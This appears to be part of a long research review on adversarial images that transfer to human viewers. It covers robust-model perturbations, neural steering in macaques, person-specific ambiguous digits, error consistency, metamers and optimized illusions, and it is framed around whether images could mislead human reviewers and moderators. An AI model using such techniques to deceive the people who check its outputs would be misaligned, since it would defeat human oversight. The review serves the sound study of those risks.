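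The effect also extended beyond the photographs the networks had trained on. Targeted changes succeeded 51 percent of the time on animal pictures from another source and 55 percent on everyday photographs, some of them taken with a smartphone. They succeeded 70 percent of the time when starting from pure noise, but the results often did not look like convincing animals, which shows how much a forced choice can inflate the success rate for crude pictures. The researchers could also steer people towards animals outside the original nine, such as koalas and octopuses, by moving the network's internal description of a picture towards the average description of 60 examples, though this worked less well. When they aimed at two animals at once, people often split their answers between the intended pair.

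### How large a budget of 30 is

An L2 budget means little until we know the scale of the pixel values. In the methods, each value runs from 0 to 1, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of them. If the whole budget were spread evenly, each value would move by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{30}{388} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 levels on the usual scale of 255. That is ten times the smallest change Veerabadran and colleagues tested, and somewhat more than their largest, which was 16. An L2 budget also allows an uneven change. An optimizer that left three quarters of the values alone could move the remaining quarter by about 39 levels each.

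Changes of this size are not subtle, but size alone cannot explain the result. Random noise of the same L2 size hardly affected people, nor did the standard network's perturbations. The 2018 experiment allowed changes of up to 32 levels per value, which can add up to a larger total change, but it still needed brief glimpses and masks to produce modest effects. The 2023 study differs most in the direction of its changes, which came from a better surrogate.

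### Whether the picture has become something else

If an optimizer adds enough turtle features to a photograph of a dog, people who answer "turtle" may be right about what the picture now shows. Calling their answer an error assumes that the original label still applies.

Gaziv and colleagues argue that their changes are small compared with the distances between natural photographs. Two photographs from their collection are typically about 130 apart on the L2 measure, and the largest possible distance is 388. A picture altered by 30 is much closer to its original than to a typical other photograph. They chose 30 as the limit because random noise up to about that size hardly changes people's answers. They call the altered pictures "wormholes", short routes through the space of images from one perceived category to a very different one. The blending test supports their argument, since moving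 an image the same distance towards a real picture of the target had no effect.

However, pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's content has changed. On a blank white page of the same size, turning one pixel black changes three values from 1 to 0, so turning 300 pixels black is a change with an L2 size of $\sqrt{900} = 30$. That is enough to draw a thin outline of a fish about half as wide as the page, and a viewer who then reports seeing a fish has not been fooled. Conversely, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels can produce a large distance without changing its content.

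The test that Elsayed and colleagues used in 2018 also supports the objection. They treated the original label as correct because viewers with unlimited time generally still gave it. In the 2023 follow-up, people who saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds did not return to the original label, so by the 2018 standard many of these pictures probably have changed category. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because participants had only nine buttons, could not answer "a dog with strange markings" or "this has been edited", and were not asked whether the pictures looked altered.

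Unlike Gaziv and colleagues, the LessWrong post's author believes that no small change could make people see a cat as, say, a rocket, even if researchers had complete access to the brain's workings. They disagree partly about what counts as small, since the budget of 30 is ten times the L2 budget of 3 that researchers commonly use for adversarial training. The 2023 results show that people are far more sensitive to changes in some directions than their responses to random noise would suggest, which is a discovery about vision whether or not their answers count as mistakes. The results do not show that an unnoticeable change would make people name the wrong object.

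Whether a changed image misleads a reviewer depends on what the reviewer has to decide. A moderator deciding whether an image shows an animal being hurt can reasonably judge it as it now looks, but an investigator who treats the same image as a record of what a camera recorded will reach a false conclusion, as with any skilfully retouched photograph. Image editors and generators can already produce such false pictures. What is mainly new is that software found the deceptive changes automatically, at a rate of 100 pictures in under five minutes on one processor.

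A second viewer would also offer little protection. If two people each fail to name the original category for 90 percent of the pictures, they must both fail on at least 80 percent of them.

### Steering neurons in the visual cortex

Behavioural tests measure only the last step of perception. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) studies an earlier step in macaques, activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which is the highest stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects. The researchers recorded from sites that each pick up several neurons. They wanted to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting neighbouring ones, using only changes to what the animal was looking at.

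Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, typically at ten sites. Overnight they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to design perturbations for new pictures. On the second day, they showed the monkey the new pictures with and without the perturbations. They ran six experiments in three monkeys.

In one example, a site that normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, depending on the picture, averaged 514 on altered pictures that looked nearly unchanged to the researchers. When the goal was to raise the responses of several sites together in set proportions, the typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' normal responses. Four standard deviations cover almost the whole normal range. The intended shift was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one on single pictures, and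 4.9 times as large when averaged over several, because the side effects partly cancelled out. The researchers also produced a recognizable MIT logo in the pattern of responses across 11 sequences of pictures, each designed to evoke one column of the logo.

These results are less alarming for human oversight than they sound. The researchers had electrodes in the animal's brain and a day's recordings from the sites they wanted to steer, yet the fitted model still overestimated how strongly and precisely they could steer them. The model also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture, so an attacker would have to know each picture in advance or alter it almost instantly. Most importantly, the study did not test what the monkeys perceived. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same percept, in which case a strong change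 in neural activity need not alter what an animal sees. They also speculate that such changes might reach connected areas such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, without disturbing ordinary vision. If that happened in people, asking reviewers what they see would not reveal it, but there is no evidence yet that it can happen.

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of control to compare two surrogate models, fitted to recordings from face-selective regions in two macaques. One model was based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on a robust one, and they predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from pictures meant to suppress a site's activity to pictures meant to enhance it. The correlation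 between intended and actual responses was 0.86 for the robust model and 0.47 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.71 and 0.31 in the second. The robust model's changes tended to emphasize the contours of faces, while the standard model's changes affected textures more, such as hair and fur.

A wider comparison found the same pattern. In *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, a conference abstract, Wang (2025) describes recordings from five macaques and models based on ten networks, including vision transformers. Adversarially trained versions of both main network designs controlled neurons most consistently. Reznik and colleagues cite a systematic evaluation by Prince and colleagues (2026) as evidence that robust models control neurons better than non-robust ones, but their own tests show that robust models still classify some images differently from people.

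Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, report three findings from that evaluation. A model that predicts neurons' responses well may still fail to control them. Models that fail at control tend to add very fine detail to pictures, and neurons respond only weakly to it. Some models that cannot produce effective pictures can still recognize which pictures made by other models will be effective. This last finding suggests that software might screen for such images without being able to make them, which could help defenders, but the researchers tested it on neurons and not on people's judgements.

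They explain the gap between prediction and control with a simplified linear example. Suppose a neuron responds to a coarse feature of a picture, such as an outline, with a weight of 1, and ignores fine detail. Across natural pictures, the outline feature varies with a standard deviation of 10, and the fine detail varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A model that wrongly gives the fine detail a weight of 5 will still make predictions that correlate with the neuron's responses at above 0.99, because its errors have a standard deviation of just 0.5. But when an optimizer uses the model to increase the neuron's response, it follows the model's weights and adds five units of fine detail for every unit of outline. Only $1/\sqrt{26}$, about a fifth, of the length of the change goes into the outline, so the neuron responds only about a fifth as much as it would to a change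 of the same length in the outline alone.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports that an imperceptible change to a picture drastically altered the response that a model built on a standard network predicted for brain regions specialized in faces, places and bodies. The same weakness may explain why standard classifiers label photographs well but are poor guides to human errors. Good predictions on ordinary images are weak evidence that a surrogate model can find the unusual images that affect people.

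### Images on which two people disagree

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) did not tailor their animal pictures to individual viewers, and they left open whether each of their wormholes affects everyone or only some people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied individual differences directly, mainly with ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one that some people read as a 3 and others as a 5.

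The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and steered it with classifiers. In one method, they steered it toward pictures that one classifier confidently labeled as, say, a 3 and another confidently labeled as a 7. The diffusion model kept the results looking like plausible handwriting. After exclusions, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 of these pictures.

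They then adjusted their classifiers to these answers. Adjusting to the whole group improved the prediction of people's choices by about 20 percent, and adjusting further to one person's answers added about 5 percent for that person. This second adjustment helped for 241 of the 246 people. So most of what the models learned was shared between people, and a smaller part was specific to each person. For one of the networks, the correlation between the model's uncertainty about a picture and people's disagreement about it rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after the group adjustment.

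In the manipulation experiment, Wei and colleagues tested whether that smaller part was enough to steer people. They brought 18 people into the laboratory in six groups of three and paired each person with both others in their group, which gave 18 pairs. Each person first judged 500 pictures, and the researchers fitted a model to that person's answers. For each pair, they generated about 180 new pictures designed to make the two people's models classify them as different digits. Both people judged these pictures in a second round.

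The researchers counted a picture as a success if the two people chose the two intended digits, one each, even if each person chose the digit meant for the other. A second measure, the targeted ratio, is the share of successes in which each person chose the digit meant for them. That share should be around half if the models had learned nothing about the individuals.

Compared with the first-round pictures, the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points and the targeted ratio by about 12. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The share of pictures on which at least one person chose neither intended digit fell by 4 points, and the share on which both people chose the same intended digit rose by 1. For a pair who saw 180 pictures, a 3-point gain means about five more pictures that divided them. The rise in the targeted ratio is more interesting because it shows that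 the models had learned something about how each person resolves an ambiguous digit, not just which digits are ambiguous in general.

This falls well short of making images that deceive a particular reviewer. The pictures were designed to be ambiguous, so the models influenced which of two reasonable readings a person chose but did not make anyone misread a clear digit. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only object recognition, and that predictions of individual choices are much less accurate than predictions in ordinary classification tasks. They propose using the fitted models to choose which pictures to show each person next, so that researchers could learn more about individual differences from fewer trials.

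They needed only a modest amount of data, though. Five hundred answers can be collected in a short laboratory session, and a professional rater or moderator may leave a record of many more. None of these studies tested whether a system could use such a record to predict that person's errors on realistic material. If it could, disagreement between two reviewers would no longer reliably indicate an ordinary borderline case, because a system could have caused the disagreement on purpose.

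## How far people and neural networks fail on the same images

An attacker who optimizes against a surrogate can find only the human errors that the surrogate predicts. Networks that label ordinary photographs as accurately as people do may still mislabel different ones. Researchers have therefore compared people and networks on images that produce errors. Some of these experiments also measure how closely one person's errors match another's, which matters just as much for oversight.

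### Guessing what a network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, collected images that other researchers had made to fool networks without considering human vision. Many were "fooling images", patterns of lines, blobs or coloured static that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In the first experiment, 200 people recruited online each saw 48 such patterns. For each pattern, they were shown the network's label and one drawn at random from the other 47 images, and guessed which the network had given. They picked the network's label 74 percent of the time.

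Seven more experiments used other images and tasks. In one, people answered "What is this?" instead of guessing a machine's answer, and the result was much the same. In every experiment, most participants agreed with the network more often than chance, so Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks classify such images in related ways.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this way of counting hides how weak the agreement was. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. If everyone guessed at random, about 26 percent would get two or more matches and 37 percent exactly one, so this method would give 45 percent agreement. The real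 participants scored about 90 percent, so they were not just guessing, but none of the 335 matched the network on even half the images.

The table sets the original measure beside the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
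| Fooling patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling patterns, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, pick one of eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine options | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
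| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* applied a stricter version of the original measure, counting only participants and images whose results were statistically distinguishable from chance. In the first experiment, this lowered the share of participants showing agreement from 98 to 81.2 percent and the share of images from 94 to 85.4 percent. The agreement is therefore real but modest.

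Agreement also depends heavily on which wrong answers people can choose. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the fooling patterns, with four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. When the researchers chose alternatives that shared features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5 percent. For example, the network labeled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano" with over 99 percent confidence, choosing among all 1,000 of its labels. People chose between "volcano" and three alternatives that share the orange curve: a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

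This is a harsh test, because the researchers picked the alternatives by eye to be tempting. But the two conditions together explain the original result well. People can see that an orange curve suits a volcano better than a bagel, but see nothing in it that makes it a volcano in particular. Zhou and Firestone similarly noted that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. They also doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda.

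Agreement also depended on the choice of images. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced each pattern with the least convincing of five that the same method had produced for the same category, agreement fell below chance. They also made new static-like patterns to fool two networks, and people did not agree with the networks more often than chance on any of them.

Their last experiment comes closest to an attacker's situation. They chose 20 patterns that ten different networks labelled confidently and almost unanimously. This should favour features that matter to more than one network. People picked the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were tempting. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on the label more than 90 percent of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10 percent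 of the time. People agreed with one another more than with the networks. An image that fools many networks is therefore not necessarily more likely to fool people, at least when the networks have similar designs and training.

### Errors on distorted photographs

Fooling images start from a network's errors, but people who review images are more exposed to the errors that people make. Those errors are easier to study with photographs made hard to recognize by blur, noise or low contrast. Researchers can get the right answer from the original photograph.

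Researchers compare two observers with a measure called error consistency. *LAION-C* (2025), a test set of distorted images, explains it as the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the most that could be achieved beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Here $c$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Suppose two people are each right on 80 percent of images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent, so $c_{\text{expected}}$ is 0.68. If they are instead both wrong on 12 percent, they must both be right on 72 percent, which makes $c_{\text{observed}}$ 0.84 and $\kappa$ 0.5. The second person then gets wrong 60 percent of the images that the first gets wrong.

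*LAION-C* reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for networks compared with people, even though these networks had learned from very large collections of web images. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they lowered human accuracy, then compared networks with people. Models trained on images and text were the most consistently similar to people, but no model's errors matched human errors as well as people's errors matched each other. The match between people weakened sharply only when the distortion was so strong that they were guessing. People's shared errors therefore depend on seeing something in the image, as a reviewer would when looking at a plausible but misleading output.

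More accurate networks do not necessarily predict people better. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) calculates that the highest error consistency any model could reach with the people in a standard test is 0.674, and only if the model gets about a third of the distorted images wrong. As accuracy approaches 100 percent, the highest possible consistency approaches zero, because a model that makes no errors has none in common with people. Removing fine detail from the images before they reached the network made its errors more like human ones but lowered its accuracy somewhat.

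Part of this follows from how the measure works, but other measures show a similar pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models and longer training improved classification but made the models' responses to distorted images less like human judgements. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found the same trade-off in which parts of an image a network relies on, and removed it by also training networks on records of which parts people find informative. Adjusting networks to people's answers also helped with the ambiguous digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. An attacker who wants a good surrogate may therefore gain more from data about people than from a more capable classifier.

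### Images that only one network recognizes

A surrogate can also fail by treating images as alike when people see them as completely different. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. For example, two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks, which are different images that a network treats as alike, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

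Researchers recorded a network's activity at one stage while it processed a natural image, such as a photo of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. All later stages depend only on this activity, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people, people should also recognize a dog in the new image.

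About 20 people per experiment sorted metamers into 16 categories. They recognized most of those made from early network stages, which still closely resembled the original photographs. With metamers from the last stages, they did little better than chance for all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, and many of the images looked like noise. Feather and colleagues found the same for sound, where their networks recognized words in recordings that people heard as noise.

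Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Among adversarially trained networks, however, robustness did not correlate significantly with how recognizable the metamers were (correlation of 0.31). Other networks also failed to recognize most late-stage metamers of standard networks, largely the same ones that people failed on. This suggests that much of the difference between a network and people is specific to that network.

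Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found a related pattern with images altered so heavily that the correct label no longer made sense to a viewer, though a network still gave it with full confidence. A second network gave the same label for about 97 percent of handwritten digits, but for only 36 percent of small colour photographs and 10 percent of larger ones. This drop suggests that the peculiarities of individual networks matter more as images become richer. The evidence about people adds little to the work of Feather and colleagues because it comes from a pilot with five participants.

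Using several networks at once should then remove some of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers optimized against several networks in turn can look natural and recognizable, even when they match the networks' late stages. This seems to conflict with the finding that some patterns fooled ten networks but not people. The difference may be that a metamer has to reproduce a network's detailed response to a real photograph, while a fooling image only has to produce the intended label. Several networks can more easily share a crude rule for "volcano" than a detailed response that omits what makes a volcano recognizable to people.

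Nobody can run the same procedure on a person, because nobody can compute the gradients it needs. *MAME* describes a more direct method, in which people's responses guide the search for human metamers. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that each person might also have peculiarities that such a procedure would expose. They think this is less likely, because changes in training and design greatly reduced the peculiarities of networks, so a recognition system need not have so many.

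### Making networks disagree

Ordinary photographs are a poor way to choose between surrogates because good networks give mostly the same answers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead generated images on which two networks confidently disagree. For networks A and B and classes $y_a$ and $y_b$, the simplest version of their score is

$$c(x) = \min\{P_A(y_a \mid x),\; P_B(y_b \mid x)\}.$$

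The score is high only if A and B are each confident that the image shows a different digit, for example a 7 for A and a 3 for B. A person who says "7" contradicts B, one who says "3" contradicts A, and one who sees no digit contradicts both. The test therefore doesn't need an independent right answer, which avoids one of the main difficulties in making adversarial examples for people.

Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 images of ordinary handwritten digits. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, people often saw no digit in it. The best predictor of their ratings was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like as well as how to tell digits apart. In a second test with small photographs, a partly generative model did best. None of the models fully explained the human ratings.

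Robust networks had done better than standard ones in this early work, and they also guided the image changes that most altered what people reported seeing. Reznik and colleagues tested whether four leading robust classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, place the borders between categories where people do. Earlier researchers had adjusted pixels freely to make robust networks disagree, but the resulting images often showed nothing recognizable. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among the outputs of an image generator, which kept the pictures looking like objects.

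The eight categories were two furry animals, a bird, a frog and four vehicles. For each of the six pairs of networks and each of the 56 ordered pairs of categories, the study kept the three most controversial pictures, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, so ten people judged each picture. Participants chose between the two networks' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

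Each network matched people's choices about as often as chance, between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, on the pictures made to expose its failures. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

The design fixes the average of the four networks at 50 percent, because the two networks behind each picture always gave opposite answers and every human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them. The informative result is that no network did better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose preferences followed one of the networks, with as much variation as real people showed, that network matched 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the choices. The result did not come from pictures that people found ambiguous. The networks matched 45.3 to 54.5 percent of choices when all ten viewers agreed, and 48.0 to 52.6 percent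 when viewers were certain. On a measure that took confidence into account, only the two convolutional networks matched people's choices, and the match was weak.

Networks that were not used to make a picture give a fairer estimate of how well robust models predict people. The four networks each matched people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on pictures made with the other three. Seventeen other robust networks averaged 67.3 percent over all the pictures, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The more robust of these networks were no better at predicting people.

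The 67.3 percent comes from pictures chosen because leading networks disagreed about them, so agreement on typical photographs is surely higher. All the networks had also been trained against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4 levels, and Gaziv and colleagues had found such networks to be worse guides to human perception than those trained with an L2 budget. But an attacker is interested in unusual images, and on these a surrogate can give high confidence to a wrong prediction of what people will see.

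The agreement among people is less reassuring, because an image that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead another. Pairs of people agreed on the generated pictures 81.3 percent of the time. If every picture split viewers in the same proportion, about nine in ten would have given the more popular answer. These pictures have no correct label, so this figure doesn't measure whether people make similar mistakes, but Xu and colleagues found that they did on distorted photographs.

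People may agree this closely partly because nobody has been able to optimize an image directly against one of them. Each network in the experiment responded much less like a person to images optimized against it than to images optimized against other networks. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people could have similar hidden weaknesses. If they do, a second reviewer would help more against an attack on one person than you would expect from the 81.3 percent figure.

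### From errors in noise to errors nearby

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that if a classifier makes even occasional errors on images with random noise, most such images must be very close to one it gets wrong.

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of an image's $n$ pixel values produces a change whose total L2 length is almost always close to $s\sqrt{n}$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528 and the length is about $388s$. Suppose that moving the image far enough in one particular direction, such as by making one faint pattern stronger, changes its label from "dog" to "cat". Random noise is spread over all 150,528 directions, so it moves the image only about $s$ in that one. If the noise causes an error 1 percent of the time, the border between the two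 labels must lie about $2.33s$ away, because a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time. An optimizer that changes the image only in that direction can reach the border with a change about 167 times shorter than the noise.

This example has a flat border between right and wrong answers. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian distributions to show that no other shape does better. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy versions of an image, less than half, produce errors, then

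$$\text{median distance from a noisy version to the nearest error} \;\le\; -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With $\mu$ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is $2.33s$. The theorem applies to typical noisy images. For the clean original the same distance is exact only with a flat border, but Ford and colleagues found that real networks came close to it.

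Applied naively to people, the theorem implies that tiny changes to a noisy picture would be enough to cause errors. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, random noise of length 30 raised people's error rate from 11.6 to 13.4 percent. Noise of that length has an $s$ of about 0.077, so if it caused the extra 1.8 percentage points, a typical noisy picture would lie within 0.16 of one that people get wrong. Spread evenly, a change of that length alters each pixel value by about a tenth of one brightness level, which is too little for an ordinary screen to show.

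Nobody has found anything like this, and the theorem does not really predict it. The theorem assumes that a given image either always produces an error or never does, which is true of a network that always gives the same answer to the same input. But people sometimes press the wrong button, look away or change their minds, so they can answer the same image differently. Someone who answered wrongly on a random 1 percent of trials, whatever the image, would have a 1 percent error rate even though none of the images were misleading.

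For people, an error would have to be defined as an image that a person misnames on most viewings. Researchers could estimate how often noise produces such images by showing the same people the same noisy pictures repeatedly. The similarity between people's errors on distorted photographs is partial evidence that some such images exist, because unrelated lapses would not fall on the same pictures. But those pictures may have been hard to recognize before the noise was added, and the exact pattern of noise may have made little difference. Because a person's answers to the same image vary, there is also no sharp border between the images they name correctly and those they misname, so a tiny change to an image would slightly shift the probability of an error instead of switching the answer.

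Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a nearby error exists, not how to find it. Random changes are a poor way to search because they almost entirely miss the direction that matters. A surrogate helps to the extent that its direction overlaps with the human one. In the flat-border example, an overlap (the cosine of the angle between the two directions) of 0.1 would make the necessary change ten times as long, or about $23s$, which is still far shorter than the random noise needed. A surrogate can therefore be wrong about most of what people see and still find some of their errors if larger changes are allowed. This would explain how robust networks can strongly alter what people report and yet predict their choices poorly on controversial pictures. The overlap for people is unknown, and it could be quite different for the judgements reviewers make than for naming animals.

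## Visual illusions, old and machine-made

Artists and vision scientists have found many errors in human perception without using neural networks, and some are much stronger than those that small perturbations cause. A visual illusion is a picture or scene that people see in a way that conflicts with a physical measurement of it. Unlike most of the transferred perturbations described so far, an illusion can persist however long people look at it, even after they have been told exactly how it works. People who had to choose the more cat-like omelette mostly felt that they were guessing, but people looking at a good illusion feel that they are seeing what is there.

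*Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with "The Dress", a 2015 photograph of a blue and black dress that about a third of viewers confidently call white and gold. The disagreement persists even when people look for as long as they like and answer in their own words. The adversarial pictures from 2018 worked mainly in brief glimpses. The pictures Gaziv and colleagues made with robust models fall in between, since their effect lasted for at least 800 milliseconds.

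### Shadows, distance and the edge of vision

In a well-known picture by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, a green cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Tile A, outside the shadow, looks much darker than tile B, inside it. The two are the same shade of grey, which readers can confirm by moving the cursor over the picture in *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* on the Illusions Index website.

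The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. A dark tile that reflects 30 percent of 100 units of light sends out 30 units, and so does a pale tile that reflects 60 percent of 50 units. To judge the paint, a viewer has to allow for the lighting. The MIT Perceptual Science Group describes several cues people use to do this. A tile that is lighter than its neighbours is probably pale, even in shadow. Shadows tend to have softer edges than paint, so people largely discount gradual changes in brightness. The crossing where four tiles meet also suggests that the edges come from paint rather than shadow.

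The group regards the effect as a success of human vision, because people need to know what objects are like rather than how much light they send out. Viewers judge the painted tiles in the scene correctly and misjudge only the grey on the screen. But some reviewers need to judge the colour on the screen. Someone reading a heat map, a grid whose colours stand for numbers, has to match each cell to a colour key, and the neighbouring cells can change how that colour looks. Reading the number avoids this error, which looking at the cell for longer does not correct.

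Hybrid images have a different cause. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, combined the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine edges of another:

$$H = G_1 I_1 + (1 - G_2)\, I_2.$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two pictures, broken down into light and dark stripes of different widths. The filter $G_1$ keeps the broad stripes of the first picture, and $1 - G_2$ keeps the narrow stripes of the second. In one example the cut-offs were 16 and 48 stripes across the image, spaced apart so that the two pictures didn't mix.

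Up close, the viewer sees the picture made of sharp edges, and the blurred shapes look like shadows or noise. If the viewer steps back from half a metre to five metres, the image on the retina shrinks about tenfold, the edges become too fine to see, and the blurred picture appears. Oliva and colleagues report that viewers of a good hybrid find it almost impossible to switch between the two pictures at will.

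They also describe earlier experiments with brief exposures. People who saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, and people who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first, without noticing that there were two. When people had 50 milliseconds to judge the emotion of a hybrid face, they relied on the coarse face, but when they judged its gender, they used either face about equally often.

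Shrinking a picture to a thumbnail has much the same effect as stepping back from it, so a moderator scanning thumbnails could approve one picture in a hybrid while users who open it at full size see the other. Oliva and colleagues made text that people could read from less than a metre away but not from two metres. They also found a possible way to detect hybrids. In natural photographs, edges at one level of detail tend to line up with edges at the next, but this alignment breaks down between a hybrid's two pictures. Software could check for this without knowing what either picture shows.

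The third mechanism is the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze. This comes mainly from crowding, in which nearby objects make something hard to identify even though it would be recognizable alone. Blur plays only a small part. According to *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding*, the eye's sharpness falls off so gently that people could read a whole page of ordinary print without moving their eyes if nothing else interfered. *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* gives the example of a letter A seen from the corner of the eye. When other letters surround it, the A may seem to be in the wrong place, or to merge with its neighbours into shapes that are not quite letters. Neighbours interfere when they are closer to the letter than about 0.4 to 0.5 times its distance from the point of gaze. For a letter 10 degrees away, roughly the width of a fist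 at arm's length, that means anything within about 4 or 5 degrees.

One explanation is that people keep only a statistical summary of each region in their peripheral vision, such as how many edges it contains and which way they run. Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli built a model on this idea, with regions that grow in proportion to their distance from the gaze, and used it to generate scrambled images with the same summaries as a photograph. When the regions were about half as wide as their distance from the gaze, people could not tell two of these images apart. Other researchers took this to mean that the images were metamers of real scenes.

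Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, pointed out that participants in the earlier experiment had never seen the original photographs. This matters because two patches of random static can be hard to tell apart even when either is easy to tell from a photograph. They showed people three images in a row, two identical, and asked which was different. When the scrambled regions were half as wide as their distance from the point of gaze, participants easily told the originals from the scrambled versions. The team estimated that, to make the two indistinguishable, the regions would have to shrink to 0.36 of that distance for pictures dominated by textures such as grass or gravel, and to 0.22 for pictures with faces, text or buildings.

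People therefore notice more in the periphery than the original result suggested, particularly where a picture has clear structure. Unlike the checker shadow, crowding is also easy to escape by looking straight at the object, though the viewer first needs a reason to look there.

### Illusions found by optimization

To find new illusions, Chandra and colleagues optimized pictures against a model of how people interpret scenes, in place of an image classifier. The model treats vision as Bayesian inference, in which a viewer combines an image $I$ with prior beliefs about how common each possible scene $S$ is:

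$$P(S \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(I)}.$$

Chandra and colleagues explain the approach with a thermometer. Suppose summer temperatures in San Francisco average 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 2. If it reads 100, you should believe the temperature is about 95.9, because such heat is unusual. To make you believe it is 100, the thermometer would have to read 104.8. An illusion designer solves the same kind of problem, choosing a belief and looking for an image that produces it. Chandra and colleagues wrote software that computes gradients through the whole inference, so an optimizer can search for the image directly.

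To find colour illusions, the team searched for pictures of coloured pencil erasers under unusual lighting that made the model misjudge the erasers' colours most. The 30 searches mostly produced three types of illusion, from which the team picked six pictures by hand. They recruited 60 people to report the colours they saw and kept the 35 who passed the attention checks. People chose similar colours for the control pictures, but their answers for the illusions varied widely in hue.

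Chandra and colleagues had expected this variety, because people differ in what they assume about lighting. A second reviewer would help with such an image, since two people who disagree about the colour have a reason to check it. The team also optimized faces whose expression seems to change when the light moves to the other side. Only about one search in ten gave a result the researchers found convincing, but they 3D-printed the best three and reproduced the effect with a flashlight.

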